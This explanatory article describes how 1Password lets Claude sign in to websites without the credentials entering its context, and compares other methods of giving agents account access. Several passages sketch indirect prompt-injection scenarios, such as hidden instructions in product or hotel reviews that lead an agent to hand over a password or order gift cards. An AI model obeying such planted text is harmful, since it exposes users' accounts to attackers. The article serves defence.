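# How 1Password lets Claude sign in to accounts without seeing the passwords

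## What 1Password and Anthropic released, and the problem it addresses

1Password for Claude is a Mac integration that lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, sign in to websites with the logins a person keeps in 1Password, a password manager. The two companies released it on 16 July 2026. When Claude reaches a login page during a task, it requests the login from 1Password. If the user approves, usually with a fingerprint, 1Password enters the username, password and any one-time code directly into the page. In *1Password for Claude*, Cohen and Culea (2026) call this a "zero-exposure architecture", meaning that the credentials, the secrets that prove to a website who someone is, never enter the model or its memory.

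According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the integration needs a paid Claude plan (Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise) and an individual, family or business 1Password account. Anthropic also calls the product a beta in that guide, a label that Cohen and Culea do not use. On Team and Enterprise plans, the integration stays off until an owner of the organisation switches it on. It handles logins and one-time codes but not payment cards or identity details, which 1Password plans to add later, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic's Claude* (2026). 1Password also warns that the integration does not support passkeys, the cryptographic keys that some sites accept in place of a password, and that buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work.

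### The parts involved

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking and typing in a browser, as well as answering in text. Claude acts as an agent when Anthropic's software lets it operate a browser.

That software includes Claude Desktop, the app on the user's computer; Cowork, a part of Claude; and Claude in Chrome, a browser extension. A user gives Cowork a whole task, such as finding and filling in a form, and it works through the steps. The extension is the part that interacts with web pages. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists its permissions, which let Claude read the text of a page, click, type and take screenshots. A user can start a task in Claude Desktop and watch Claude carry it out in Chrome, or start it from a panel beside the page. On most plans, tasks started from the panel now run as Cowork sessions too.

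Cowork also has its own browser inside the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, people without the Chrome extension get this browser by default. They have to install the extension before they can use 1Password for Claude.

Claude's context is everything it works from during a task, including the user's request, earlier messages, the text of pages it has opened, and screenshots. A model can repeat anything in its context, including secrets, and the software around it can log anything there. When the companies write that Claude never "sees" a password, they mean that the password never enters this context.

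A password manager keeps a person's logins in an encrypted store called a vault, where each entry is called an item. Its browser extension offers to save a login when the user first types it and later fills it in on the same site, a feature called autofill. 1Password can also produce one-time codes, the short numbers that many sites require as a second proof of identity at sign-in. It computes each code from a stored secret and the current time, and the code typically expires after about thirty seconds.

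### The choice at the login page

Claude can compare prices or read reviews on the open web without credentials. Cohen and Culea write that at a login page, the user has to either give the agent the password or stop and do the task by hand, and SiliconANGLE describes the same two options. Signing in by hand keeps the password safe, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating, because the user has to be at the computer each time Claude reaches a login page.

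The choice is a little less stark than the launch post suggests. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, so it doesn't have to log in to sites where the user is already signed in. It still needs a login when a site has logged the user out, or when the task involves an account the user hasn't opened in Chrome.

The quick way to get an agent past a sign-in page is to paste the password into the chat. 1Password warns developers that a secret pasted into an AI-driven browser at sign-in can leak into the model's context. When announcing a later product, 1Password (2026) said that the agent's software usually then saves a copy for next time, and the user loses track of where the copies are.

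### What can happen to a password in the context

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the danger into five stages. The paper is about API keys, the long strings that one program uses to prove its identity to another, but a password pasted into a chat follows the same path.

1. Introduction: a user types or pastes the secret into a message.
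2. Propagation: the surrounding systems copy it into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger: a malicious instruction, or an ordinary mistake by the model, leads to its disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: whoever holds the secret uses every power that comes with it.
5. Persistence: the secret goes on working outside the conversation where it leaked.

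A one-time code mostly escapes the fifth stage, because it expires. A password works until someone changes it.

The second stage needs no attacker. Sessions in the Claude in Chrome side panel run as Cowork sessions and are saved to the user's history, where the user can reopen them on the web or on a phone. A password pasted into a session would be saved with it. Local files can be worse. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reported that two AI coding programs, Cursor and Windsurf, kept logs of whole conversations, including any credentials in them, in files that any account on the same computer could read. Neither program is Anthropic's, and the test dates from April 2025, so it is evidence that this kind of leak happens but not evidence about Claude's own logs.

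The trigger for the third stage that security researchers worry about most is prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, email or file that an agent mistakes for instructions and follows. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker types the instruction to the model, from an indirect form, in which the instruction is hidden in outside material that the model reads. The indirect form is the greater risk in practice, because an agent on the web reads so much text written by strangers. If a user has pasted a shop password into the chat and Claude then opens a page of product reviews, the page could contain a hidden instruction to enter that password into an attacker's "verification" form. If Claude followed it, the attacker would have the password, and the user might not notice.

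No one has a reliable defence against prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten defences, none of which proved robust, and Anthropic acknowledges that its browser safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it. If the password is kept out of Claude's context, Claude cannot reveal it even when a planted instruction fools the model, so this protection does not depend on Claude recognising the attack.

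Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, before and after a vault takes over the handling of secrets. Their score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. Indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, because an attacker can still steer what the agent does with the access it has. The score for a connection with more access than the task needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements by researchers at Corvic AI, which has its own vault, and they only rank the threats. The ranking is still plausible, because hiding a secret does much more to prevent its theft than to prevent misuse of the account it unlocks.

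The same researchers ran 16 checks on Corvic's vault, and all 16 had the results they predicted. In one, a program that held no credential successfully sent a request to the code-hosting site GitHub. So software can use a secret on an agent's behalf without giving it to the agent, at least between programs. The researchers did not test browser tools, the harder case 1Password had to solve, where the secret has to pass through a web page that the agent is also reading.

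### 1Password's rules for AI

A year before the release, 1Password had already decided not to pass raw credentials to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Securing the agentic future* (Srinivas, 2025), published that July, explained why. Prompt injection could make an agent reveal the credentials, and systems might retain them unintentionally. There is also no good way to take a secret back once it is in the context, because the agent may already have stored it or shared it with another tool. The user's real remedy then is to change the password at the website.

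A few weeks later DePriest (2025), in *The security principles guiding 1Password’s approach to AI*, turned this into a general rule: "Raw credentials should never enter the LLM context" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system Claude is). Several of the other principles in that post also shaped the product:

- Fixed rules must decide who gets access, never a model's judgement. The user should approve in a prompt from a trusted program, because a model could ask for one thing in the chat while the user in fact grants another.
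- An agent gets only what it needs, and only when it needs it.
- Every use of a credential should leave a record.
- Users should know what the AI can see and what it cannot.

The first of these explains why the login request appears in a window from the 1Password app and not as a message from Claude. DePriest also made ease of use a requirement alongside security, which matters because people who find the secure method tedious will go back to pasting passwords.

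1Password sells the solution that these principles call for, but OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, also supports the central rule. Kenney and colleagues report that OWASP recommends keeping access tokens away from the model and letting ordinary code handle privileged operations.

### The case the companies make

The companies say Claude can use a credential without seeing it. Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, said in the launch post that Claude knows it used a login but does not need the password or code in its context. Anthropic says the same and adds that the password never reaches its own systems. 9to5Mac's *1Password now lets Claude sign in to websites without seeing your passwords* (2026) and Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* both attribute this description to the companies and include no tests of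 their own.

The argument for convenience is that people would otherwise abandon some tasks at the login page. In one of Cohen and Culea's examples, a user whose Audible credits are about to expire asks Claude to pick a title from the wishlist, approves the sign-in, and finds the audiobook in the library. In the other, a small-business owner asks for a summary of revenue from Stripe, a payments service, and gets it without typing a password or a code. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* noted that one task can also span several sites. Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, made the argument about trust in October 2026, speaking of reaching people who have "never before let an agent near their accounts".

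The Stripe example is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own advice. Its product page, *Claude in Chrome*, tells users to avoid banking, health records and "anything involving credentials". Elsewhere, Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in a browser to manage financial accounts. Taken literally, the warning about credentials would rule out the whole integration, so it more likely means that Anthropic still considers a signed-in agent risky, however it signed in. If so, an Audible account is a better place to start than a Stripe dashboard.

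In its account of the integration's security, 1Password limits its guarantees to storing, approving, delivering and filling credentials. It leaves Claude's behaviour after sign-in to Anthropic's safeguards. Vargas (2026) made this limit the main caveat in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*, published the day after the launch.

### From the forerunner to other agents

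The July release was one step in a series that began the previous autumn:

- **8 October 2025.** 1Password opened early access to Secure Agentic Autofill, for customers of Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents on its own servers, as Business Wire (2025) reported. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, gave the difficulty of revoking long-lived credentials as one of the reasons for it.
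- **17 March 2026.** 1Password (2026) announced Unified Access, a platform with which companies find the agents and exposed secrets on their systems, secure them and, in a part still to come, audit their use. Among the partners was Anthropic, which was to let 1Password fill logins, with the user's consent, through the Claude browser extension, Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code.
- **16 July 2026.** 1Password for Claude came out, on the Mac only. The 1Password browser extension gained Agentic Mode, which hides its interface while an agent controls the browser, on the same day.
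- **22 October 2026.** 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the approach to other companies' assistants. McNeal (2026), in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*, named Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot as the first, with Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works inside a team's existing tools, to follow.

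## Choosing how to give an agent access to an account

Filling a login from a separate password manager, as 1Password does, is one of six common ways to get an agent into an account. The user can also type the password into the chat, sign in by hand, let the agent use a browser that is already signed in, or rely on the browser's own password manager. The sixth way is for the website to give the agent's software a token instead of a password, using a standard called OAuth. A token is a long random string that stands for a limited set of permissions. Some sites also let an account owner create a similar string, called an API key.

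| Method | Who holds the secret | What the agent can do | How the user ends the access | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password typed into the chat | The user, the model's context, and any logs or saved copies | Almost anything the user can | Change the password and sign out everywhere | Sites that accept a password |
| Signing in by hand | The user | Almost anything the user can | Sign out | Any site, including those that use passkeys |
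| Browser already signed in | The browser, as a cookie | Almost anything the user can, on every signed-in site | Sign out | Any site the user has signed in to |
| Browser's own password manager | Google Password Manager, in the case of Chrome | Almost anything the user can | Delete the site's permission, then sign out | Sites with a saved login |
| Separate password manager | 1Password | Almost anything the user can | The approval ends with the task; the user still has to sign out | Sites with a saved login where Claude in Chrome can act |
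| OAuth token | The agent's software holds the token; the user keeps the password | Only what the token permits | Revoke the token at the website or let it expire | Sites that support it |
| Restricted API key | The software to which the owner gives the key | Only what the key permits | Expire the key at the website | Sites that offer such keys |

Many websites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address. Otherwise, the first five methods all give the agent a session with the user's full powers.

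### Using the person's own login

Wang observed that people often type a password into the chat so that a waiting agent can continue. This leaves copies of the password in prompts and agent logs. In a company, the security team can't see those copies because its tools for managing access were not built to track passwords there.

Signing in by hand avoids the copies. Google has made it a regular step in auto browse, a feature that lets Gemini in Chrome, the browser's AI assistant, carry out tasks on web pages. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a "Take over task" button on the tab where Gemini is working. The user clicks it, signs in, and clicks "Give back task". Gemini may also ask the user to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Signing in by hand works with any kind of sign-in, including the passkeys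 and "Sign in with Google" buttons that cause trouble for 1Password for Claude.

Using a browser that is already signed in takes no effort, but no request appears, so the user never decides whether to give the agent access to a particular account. Google warns that auto browse can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. Chrome is designed to limit Gemini to sites relevant to the task, and Gemini is meant to ask before opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data, but Google doesn't guarantee that these safeguards will work. A more dependable precaution is to give the agent a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the accounts the task needs.

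### Google's password manager and Gemini in Chrome

As of late 2026, Google Password Manager, which is part of Chrome, can also sign in to accounts for Gemini. Gemini asks the user's permission first, and Google says the password manager does not share the password with Gemini. Google does not explain how this works, while 1Password has published an explanation of its own method.

With 1Password, access lasts for the current task. Google keeps a list of sites, under the heading "Gemini can sign in for you", that Gemini can sign in to automatically until the user deletes them. This is more convenient for daily tasks, but users may forget which sites they have approved, so the list is worth checking occasionally in the settings of Google Password Manager. Deleting a site prevents future sign-ins, but the user still has to sign out of any open session.

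Google extended the feature to Gemini Spark, another of its agents, during the summer. Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) reported on 31 July that Spark could now use a person's signed-in accounts and saved logins in Chrome, starting in the United States. Spark can also work in a remote browser run by Google, but there it stops at the sign-in page until the user takes over.

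### What other password managers offered by late 2026

Proton, Bitwarden and Dashlane all had something for agents by early December 2026, but none had documented a finished equivalent of 1Password for Claude.

Proton Pass came closest to a product for ordinary users. It introduced access tokens for agents in May 2026 (Help Net Security, *Proton Pass adds monitored credential sharing for AI agents*). According to Proton's *How to use Pass access tokens*, the user chooses which vaults a token opens and how long it lasts, from one hour to a year. The agent must give a reason each time it reads an item, and Proton logs the reason for the user to review. Deleting the token ends the agent's access immediately.

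This limits which passwords the agent can get, but it doesn't hide them from the agent. Proton's *agent command* shows the agent running a command that returns the password, which then becomes part of the agent's context. The user is also meant to send the agent the token, which opens everything in the chosen vaults. A planted instruction could therefore expose the password or the token, and deleting the token wouldn't protect passwords the agent had already read. The log is useful for spotting items the agent shouldn't have opened. The stated reason is weaker evidence because the agent writes it, and if an attacker has misled the agent, it may write something that looks harmless.

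Proton gives inconsistent advice on letting agents handle money. The better advice is on its help page, which tells users to give agents read-only access to financial data and never permission to make changes. Its product page, *Give your AI agent access while staying in charge*, lists making new trades among the everyday tasks an agent could do.

Bitwarden's design is closer in spirit to 1Password's. It announced the Agent Access SDK, a free toolkit for developers, in March 2026. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* sets out the sequence:

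1. The user installs a command-line program and approves a pairing between the agent and Bitwarden.
2. The agent sends an encrypted request for one particular credential.
3. The user approves or refuses it on the command line.
4. The toolkit starts a new program and passes it the credential as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts.
5. The next request goes through the same steps.

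This suits scripts better than web pages. If the new program printed its environment variables, the password would appear in output that the agent might read. Bitwarden has promised a browser extension for approvals and is working on an integration with Browserbase, the company whose cloud browsers 1Password supported first. At the start of December, Bitwarden still called the toolkit an alpha and advised people to test it only with sample data.

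Bitwarden also has an MCP server, which lets an AI assistant unlock the vault and retrieve a password or one-time code. 1Password refuses to use MCP for raw credentials. Bitwarden strongly recommends using its server with a model that runs on the user's own computer. That advice makes sense because a retrieved secret enters the model's context, which at least stays on the machine if the model is local.

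Dashlane does not let agents operate the vault at all, and the user stays in charge of autofill and approvals. Its staff tested the extension in several AI browsers, including Perplexity's Comet, and reported that Comet's assistant could work through a plane booking while Dashlane handled the login and the forms. According to Dashlane's *Securing the human-agent future*, the company is still building a way to delegate access to agents. In February, Dashlane (2026) released a beta MCP server to business customers that lets agents query a company's audit logs for information about credentials.

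Keeper, another password manager, added MCP support to its product for company secrets in July 2025. Security Boulevard's *Keeper Security Adds Support for MCP to Secrets Management Platform* (2025) described the new support as a way to ask, in ordinary language, which people and programs are using which secrets. That helps an administrator track access, which is a different task from signing an agent in to a website.

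### How OAuth gives an agent limited access

Stripe's connector for Claude is an example of how OAuth works. A connector is a ready-made link between Claude and another service, and this one uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the parts the user sees, and the rest is how OAuth works in general.

1. The user adds the Stripe connector in Claude. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to add it to the workspace first.
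2. Claude's software opens a page on Stripe's own site, and the user signs in there. The password goes to Stripe, as in any normal sign-in.
3. Stripe shows a consent page. The user picks the accounts that Claude may reach and sets the permissions for each. OAuth calls such a permission a scope. One scope might allow reading invoices, and another might allow changing them.
4. Stripe issues a token to Claude's software and keeps a record of the scopes that go with it. The model has no need to see the token.
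5. When Claude wants something from Stripe, its software sends a request with the token attached. Stripe looks up the scopes and either carries out the request or refuses it.
6. The access runs out. Stripe ends it 14 days after the user first agreed, and the user then has to authorise Claude again. The user can end it sooner under "OAuth sessions" in Stripe's settings.

A hidden password can't reproduce the fifth step. A password only proves who is signing in. After that, the website treats every click in that browser as the user's, even if the agent made it. 1Password can refuse to fill the login, but it isn't involved in what happens afterwards. With a token, the website checks each request against what the user agreed to. If Claude only has permission to read invoices and a planted instruction leads it to try to change one, Stripe rejects the request, even if Claude doesn't notice the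 attack.

Each website decides how narrow its scopes are, and a site that offers only a single "full access" scope gives little more protection than a password. Read access can also do damage, because an agent that can read a customer list can be tricked into sending it elsewhere. Stripe advises caution about using its connector alongside others for this reason. Like a password, the token can be stolen, but a thief could use it only within its scopes and until it expires.

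The biggest limitation of tokens is that they work only if the website builds a service to accept them, and many shops, clubs and local utilities never will. A password manager doesn't need the website to build anything. Cohen and Culea say 1Password's method works on any site where Claude in Chrome can act, as long as the login is in 1Password.

### Okta's version for companies

OAuth becomes awkward in a large company because each employee has to connect each app and judge each consent page, and the security team may not know who agreed to what. Okta, which runs many companies' staff sign-in systems, leads work on Cross App Access, an extension of OAuth that moves the decision to grant access from the employee to the company.

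On 18 June 2026 Okta (2026) announced that customers could use it with Claude in beta. An administrator authorises a connector once for the whole organisation and decides which groups or roles may use it. When an employee's Claude needs the connected app, it requests access from Okta. Okta checks the request against the company's policy, issues a token with limited scopes if the policy allows it, and logs the event. When the employee leaves, the administrator deactivates their Okta account, which also ends access through the connectors.

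That last point is the strongest argument for the method, because a company that relies on individual consent has to find every connection a former employee made. But if the administrator sets the permissions too broadly, every agent in the group gets too much access, and no employee sees a consent page that might have led them to question it.

The first participating apps were Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Cross App Access has been part of the MCP standard since November 2025, so other apps can adopt it, but a company would still need another method for most of the websites its staff use. Cross App Access governs connectors and doesn't cover sites that Claude signs in to through the login page.

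### A Stripe revenue summary, two ways

Suppose a small business owner wants Claude to report last quarter's recurring subscription revenue. This is similar to the Stripe example in 1Password's launch post.

With 1Password, the owner approves the login and Claude finds the figures on the Stripe dashboard. This takes a minute and needs no setup beyond the integration. But the session lets Claude do far more than the task requires. Stripe's *User roles* lists what an administrator can do, including refunding payments, issuing credit notes and deleting customers, and the account owner can do at least as much. If Claude misread a button or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's message, only its own safeguards or the owner watching the screen could prevent an unintended refund.

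The other route is a restricted key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* says the owner sets each type of data to None, Read or Write, and every setting starts at None. For recurring revenue, the owner only needs to change Metrics to Read, which Stripe's *Metrics API* lists as the required permission. Claude's software then sends a request that names the metric and the dates, and Stripe returns the numbers. If the software tried to issue a refund with that key, Stripe would return an error.

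Stripe still marks metric queries as a preview, so some owners may have to let Claude read invoices and add them up instead. That exposes more customer data but still doesn't let it change anything.

A key pasted into the chat would be as exposed as a password. Anthropic's *Connect Stripe* describes a better method for Claude Tag, a beta product that answers questions in a team's channels. An administrator enters the key in a settings form, and a separate program adds it to outgoing requests to Stripe, so the model never receives it. Anthropic recommends a read-only key and suggests trying it on test data first.

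When the owner creates the key, Stripe asks about its intended use, and the owner should say that it is for an agent. Stripe's *API keys* explains that Stripe then applies approval rules, which require a person to approve sensitive actions such as payouts and refunds. These rules add nothing to a key that can only read metrics, but they would help if someone later widened its permissions. Stripe's MCP server has also rejected keys without this label since December 2026. The owner can open a log of every request made with the key, where unexpected requests are fairly easy to spot. If the key leaks, the owner should expire it at once, because replacing it through Stripe's rotation feature can leave the old key working for up to seven days.

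Most small-business owners will find the Stripe connector easier than a key. The tools that Anthropic lists for it include one for writing data, so an owner who wants Claude only to read has to choose read permissions on the consent page. Stripe asks a person to confirm some of the riskiest actions, including refunds and sending money. Its documentation doesn't mark cancelling a subscription or deleting a coupon as needing confirmation. For those, the owner would depend on the permissions and on Claude's setting for approving each action, which Stripe recommends turning on.

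The owner could also keep using 1Password but give Claude a login with limited access. Stripe lets an account have view-only users, so the owner could create one for Claude and save that login in 1Password. Claude would still work through the dashboard without seeing the password, but Stripe would block any changes. This also works on other sites that offer limited user roles. Business services often have them, though most personal accounts don't.

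### Which method to use

If the website has a connector that covers the task, that is usually the best choice, with the narrowest permissions the task needs. A restricted key is better for a job that runs unattended every night, if someone can set it up properly. For a company that already uses Okta, Cross App Access is the better choice for apps that support it, mainly because it makes an agent's access easier to end when an employee leaves.

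Signing in by hand still makes sense for tasks that come up once or twice a year and for sites that need a passkey. Using a browser that is already signed in is fine for accounts where a mistake would only be a nuisance, such as a news subscription. Typing a password into the chat is hard to justify except for a test account with nothing in it.

For people who keep their passwords in Chrome and use Gemini, Google's method serves much the same purpose as 1Password's. For Claude users with a Mac, 1Password is the better choice when the site has no suitable connector, the login is an ordinary password with or without a one-time code, and the user will be there to approve the request. It also helps when one task involves several such sites, since setting up a connector for each would take longer than the task. Even then, the user should be able to accept the worst thing a signed-in agent might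 do with the account. An administrator's Stripe login is too risky unless the owner first replaces it with a view-only one.

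## Connecting the apps and approving a request

1Password for Claude needs the 1Password app, the 1Password browser extension, Claude Desktop and Claude in Chrome on the same Mac. 1Password gives 8.12.28 as the minimum version for its app and extension, but names no minimum for Claude Desktop or Claude in Chrome. The newest version is a safer choice than the minimum. Version 8.12.28 came out two days before the launch, and 1Password did not list the feature in the app's release notes until 8.12.32, in August. By 1 December the app had reached 8.12.48, according to Releasebot's *1Password Mac Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements.

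Once everything is in place, the user connects the two desktop apps:

1. Open 1Password and Claude Desktop.
2. In Claude Desktop, go to Customize, then Connectors, find 1Password and select Connect.
3. A prompt appears from the 1Password app. Someone with several 1Password accounts chooses which one to connect.
4. Approve the connection with Touch ID, the Mac's fingerprint reader, or with the 1Password account password.

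Users can also connect 1Password through a banner that appears when Claude Desktop detects it, or through an offer in the chat when a task needs a login. To test the setup, the user can start a new Cowork task that requires signing in. The Connectors page has a Disconnect button.

In late August, 1Password eased the limit on buttons such as "Sign in with Google" by adding support for logins that use "supported sign-in providers" in version 8.12.34 of the extension. The release note doesn't list the providers, so the only way to find out whether a particular site works is to try it.

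### The two administrator switches

On a work account, an administrator may first have to turn on two settings, one in 1Password and one in Claude. Both are off by default.

On a 1Password Business account, the administrator signs in at 1Password.com, opens Policies, selects Manage under "Sharing and permissions", and turns on "Allow AI agents to autofill for users". On a Claude Team or Enterprise plan, an Owner opens Organization settings, then Claude in Chrome, and turns on "Password managers". The "Enable for your team" switch on the same page must also be on. An employee with a work account at only one of the two companies needs only that company's settings turned on.

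The 1Password switch applies to more than Claude. Its name refers to AI agents in general, and 1Password added support for other agents in late September. An administrator who turned it on in July for Claude alone should check which other agents employees can now connect.

Even when an employee has connected 1Password correctly, other settings on the Claude side can stop Claude from opening the login page. Anthropic turns the Chrome extension on by default for Team plans and most Enterprise plans. In organisations that have enabled HIPAA, the American rules on health data, it stays off until an Owner turns it on. Enterprise administrators can withhold the extension from particular roles, and a separate setting controls whether Cowork may use it. A company can also restrict Claude to a list of permitted sites.

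### How 1Password checks that a request comes from Claude

Any program on a Mac could identify itself as Claude, so 1Password checks the program's code signature before showing the prompt to pair (connect) the two apps. Apple issues certificates to registered developers, who use them to sign their apps. macOS can use the signature to check which developer signed an app and whether the code has changed since.

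1Password makes three checks, and each closes a gap that the others leave:

- **The signature must be valid.** A copy of Claude Desktop that someone has tampered with fails here.
- **The app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners.** Many signed apps are perfectly legitimate but have no reason to request logins.
- **The app must come from Anthropic's verified Apple developer team.** Another developer could copy Claude's name and icon but could not sign the app as Anthropic.

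If a program fails any of these checks, 1Password rejects its request. If it passes, the pairing prompt names the verified app and the 1Password account it would connect to. 1Password saves the user's decision, so the apps don't have to pair again for every task.

Pairing allows Claude to ask for logins but doesn't release any. Claude can ask only for logins in the 1Password account the user has connected. Someone who keeps bank logins in a family account and shop logins in an individual one can connect only the individual account, so that Claude can't request the bank logins.

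1Password acknowledges that the checks have limits. After pairing, it relies on Claude Desktop to work as intended. An attacker who took over that app could send requests through it, although each one would still need the user's approval. Malicious software running under the user's Mac account could interfere with the protections more directly, and 1Password doesn't claim to stop it. Such software would also threaten someone who never uses an agent, so the risk is more a reason to keep the Mac secure than to avoid the integration.

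### Separate keys for each task

A user may have Claude working on several tasks at once, so 1Password also has to tell them apart. Each run of Claude on a task is an agent session. When one starts, Claude Desktop gives it an identifier, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys tied to that identifier. Every later request must include proof that it comes from a session that holds those keys. The 1Password browser extension requires the same proof, because any other extension in the browser could try to contact it.

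1Password compares this arrangement to OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons. A website with such a button relies on Google or Apple to identify the person signing in. Similarly, 1Password relies on Claude Desktop to identify each session, and uses cryptography from then on.

Suppose a user approves an Amazon login in one session, and in another asks Claude to compare hotel reviews. One of the reviews contains a planted instruction to sign in to Amazon and order gift cards. The hotel session can't use the approved login because 1Password keeps it encrypted with keys derived from the Amazon session's secrets, which the hotel session doesn't have. The hotel session also can't detect that the user approved anything. It can only make its own request, which would bring up an Amazon prompt while the user is waiting for hotel reviews.

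The keys protect the login, but not an account that is already signed in. If the first task left Amazon signed in, a second task in the same Chrome profile could use the account without a prompt. Signing out of Amazon after the first task prevents this.

An approval lasts until the session ends. 1Password discards the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. An approval for an order check will last only minutes, but a login approved at 9 a.m. for a long task could stay available until 6 p.m.

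### A request for an Amazon order status

1Password's setup guide suggests trying the integration by asking Claude to go to Amazon, sign in and check the latest order. Claude in Chrome may first ask for permission to visit the site. That prompt comes from Anthropic, and approving it doesn't release a login.

At the sign-in page, Claude sends 1Password a short description of the action it is requesting, such as signing in to amazon.com. It can include a reason, for example that the user asked about an order.

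1Password treats every part of this message as an untrusted claim. Claude may have just read a page written by an attacker, and the attacker's words could end up in the request. If 1Password acted on those words, a false claim that the user had already agreed might be enough to release a password. 1Password therefore uses the message only to search for matching items and to show the user what Claude asked for. It displays the message as plain text, so an attacker can't use it to draw a fake button or imitate 1Password's design.

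The prompt appears in the 1Password desktop app. It names the requesting app and lists the requested access, with the matching login already selected. Cohen and Culea wrote at the launch that the prompt shows which login Claude is requesting and why. Since version 8.12.34, the user can open the reason with a button beside each item. In October, Releasebot recorded that version 8.12.42 also changed the prompt's wording and layout to make it clearer what an app or agent is about to use.

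The user then has four choices:

- **Approve** the selected login with Touch ID.
- **Swap** it for another, such as a household Amazon account instead of a business one. An arrow beside the item opens the other saved logins for the site, and a search bar finds the rest.
- **Add** further logins to the same approval.
- **Deny** the request.

After an approval, 1Password fills in the login while Claude isn't reading the page, and records the use in the item's history.

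SiliconANGLE reported that 1Password can supply logins for several sites within one task, so Claude doesn't have to keep asking. But each additional login gives a misled agent another account it could access. Unless the task clearly needs all of them, it is better to approve one login at a time, even if Claude has to ask again.

### What to check before approving

Before approving a request, the user should know which task needs the login. If that is clear, they can compare the website in the request with the address in Claude's browser tab. They should also check the username, since 1Password may have selected a work account when they meant a personal one. The stated reason should count least because the agent writes it, as with Proton's log.

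Several things should make a user suspicious:

- **The login has nothing to do with the task.** Checking an Amazon order rarely requires access to the user's bank. Requests for an email login need particular care, because a mailbox can be used to reset many other passwords.
- **The user hasn't asked Claude for anything,** or Claude was supposed to be doing something that needs no account.
- **The reason tries to persuade.** A claim of urgency, or a statement that the user has already agreed, has no place in an ordinary request.
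- **The same request returns after a refusal,** and Claude gives no explanation in the chat.
- **A familiar site has no suggested login.**

That last sign often has an innocent cause. 1Password suggests a login when the website saved with it matches the address of the sign-in page, and companies sometimes move their sign-in pages. The setup guide tells users to edit the saved address in that case, which is sensible if the page really is Amazon's. But 1Password fills a login only on pages that match its saved addresses, so choosing the Amazon login by hand on a fake page would not release the password. Adding the fake address to the item would remove that protection. Before editing anything, the user should open the site from a bookmark and check whether the address is the same.

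A refusal costs very little. The user can look at the tab, ask Claude what it was doing, and let it try again.

Reading the approval prompt carefully won't catch every attack. Suppose Claude really is on Amazon and needs to sign in to check an order, but a minute later a planted message on the order page misleads it. The prompt would have looked normal because nothing was wrong when it appeared.

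### Whether people read the prompts

Approval also depends on people paying attention, and the evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is discouraging. Claude Code has traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

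That number alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and approving nearly all of them may be correct. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it.

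Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. Their attention also declined with practice, from stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a classifier to sort actions into those to allow and those to block. The classifier stopped 89% of the commands.

People may do better in real life. The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files or money at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. But even if people rejected dangerous commands three times as often in real life, they would still approve more than half of them.

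Many Claude Code users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Some 1Password customers describe the same habit. *Show the requested credential* (2026), a post on 1Password's forum, describes a system that a customer built partly to catch malicious programs asking for secrets. The prompts did not show which secret a program was requesting, and the customer was starting to accept them "blindly". Another post, *Feature request*, criticizes the prompt for 1Password's command-line tool, which named the program and the account but not the item. One approval covered the whole account for everything running in that terminal window. Both customers were using 1Password's developer tools.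 The prompt in 1Password for Claude names the login, which is the change they were asking for.

### The case for one fingerprint per request

A login prompt appears much less often than the prompts in Anthropic's study and is easier to understand. Claude Code can ask a programmer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, while the Amazon task should produce one request from 1Password. Most people can judge whether Claude needs their Amazon account, but even a programmer can find it hard to tell what a long shell command will do.

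One result from Anthropic supports this second point. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to think harder about a proposal they can understand. But someone may reject a plan simply because they wanted the work done differently, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

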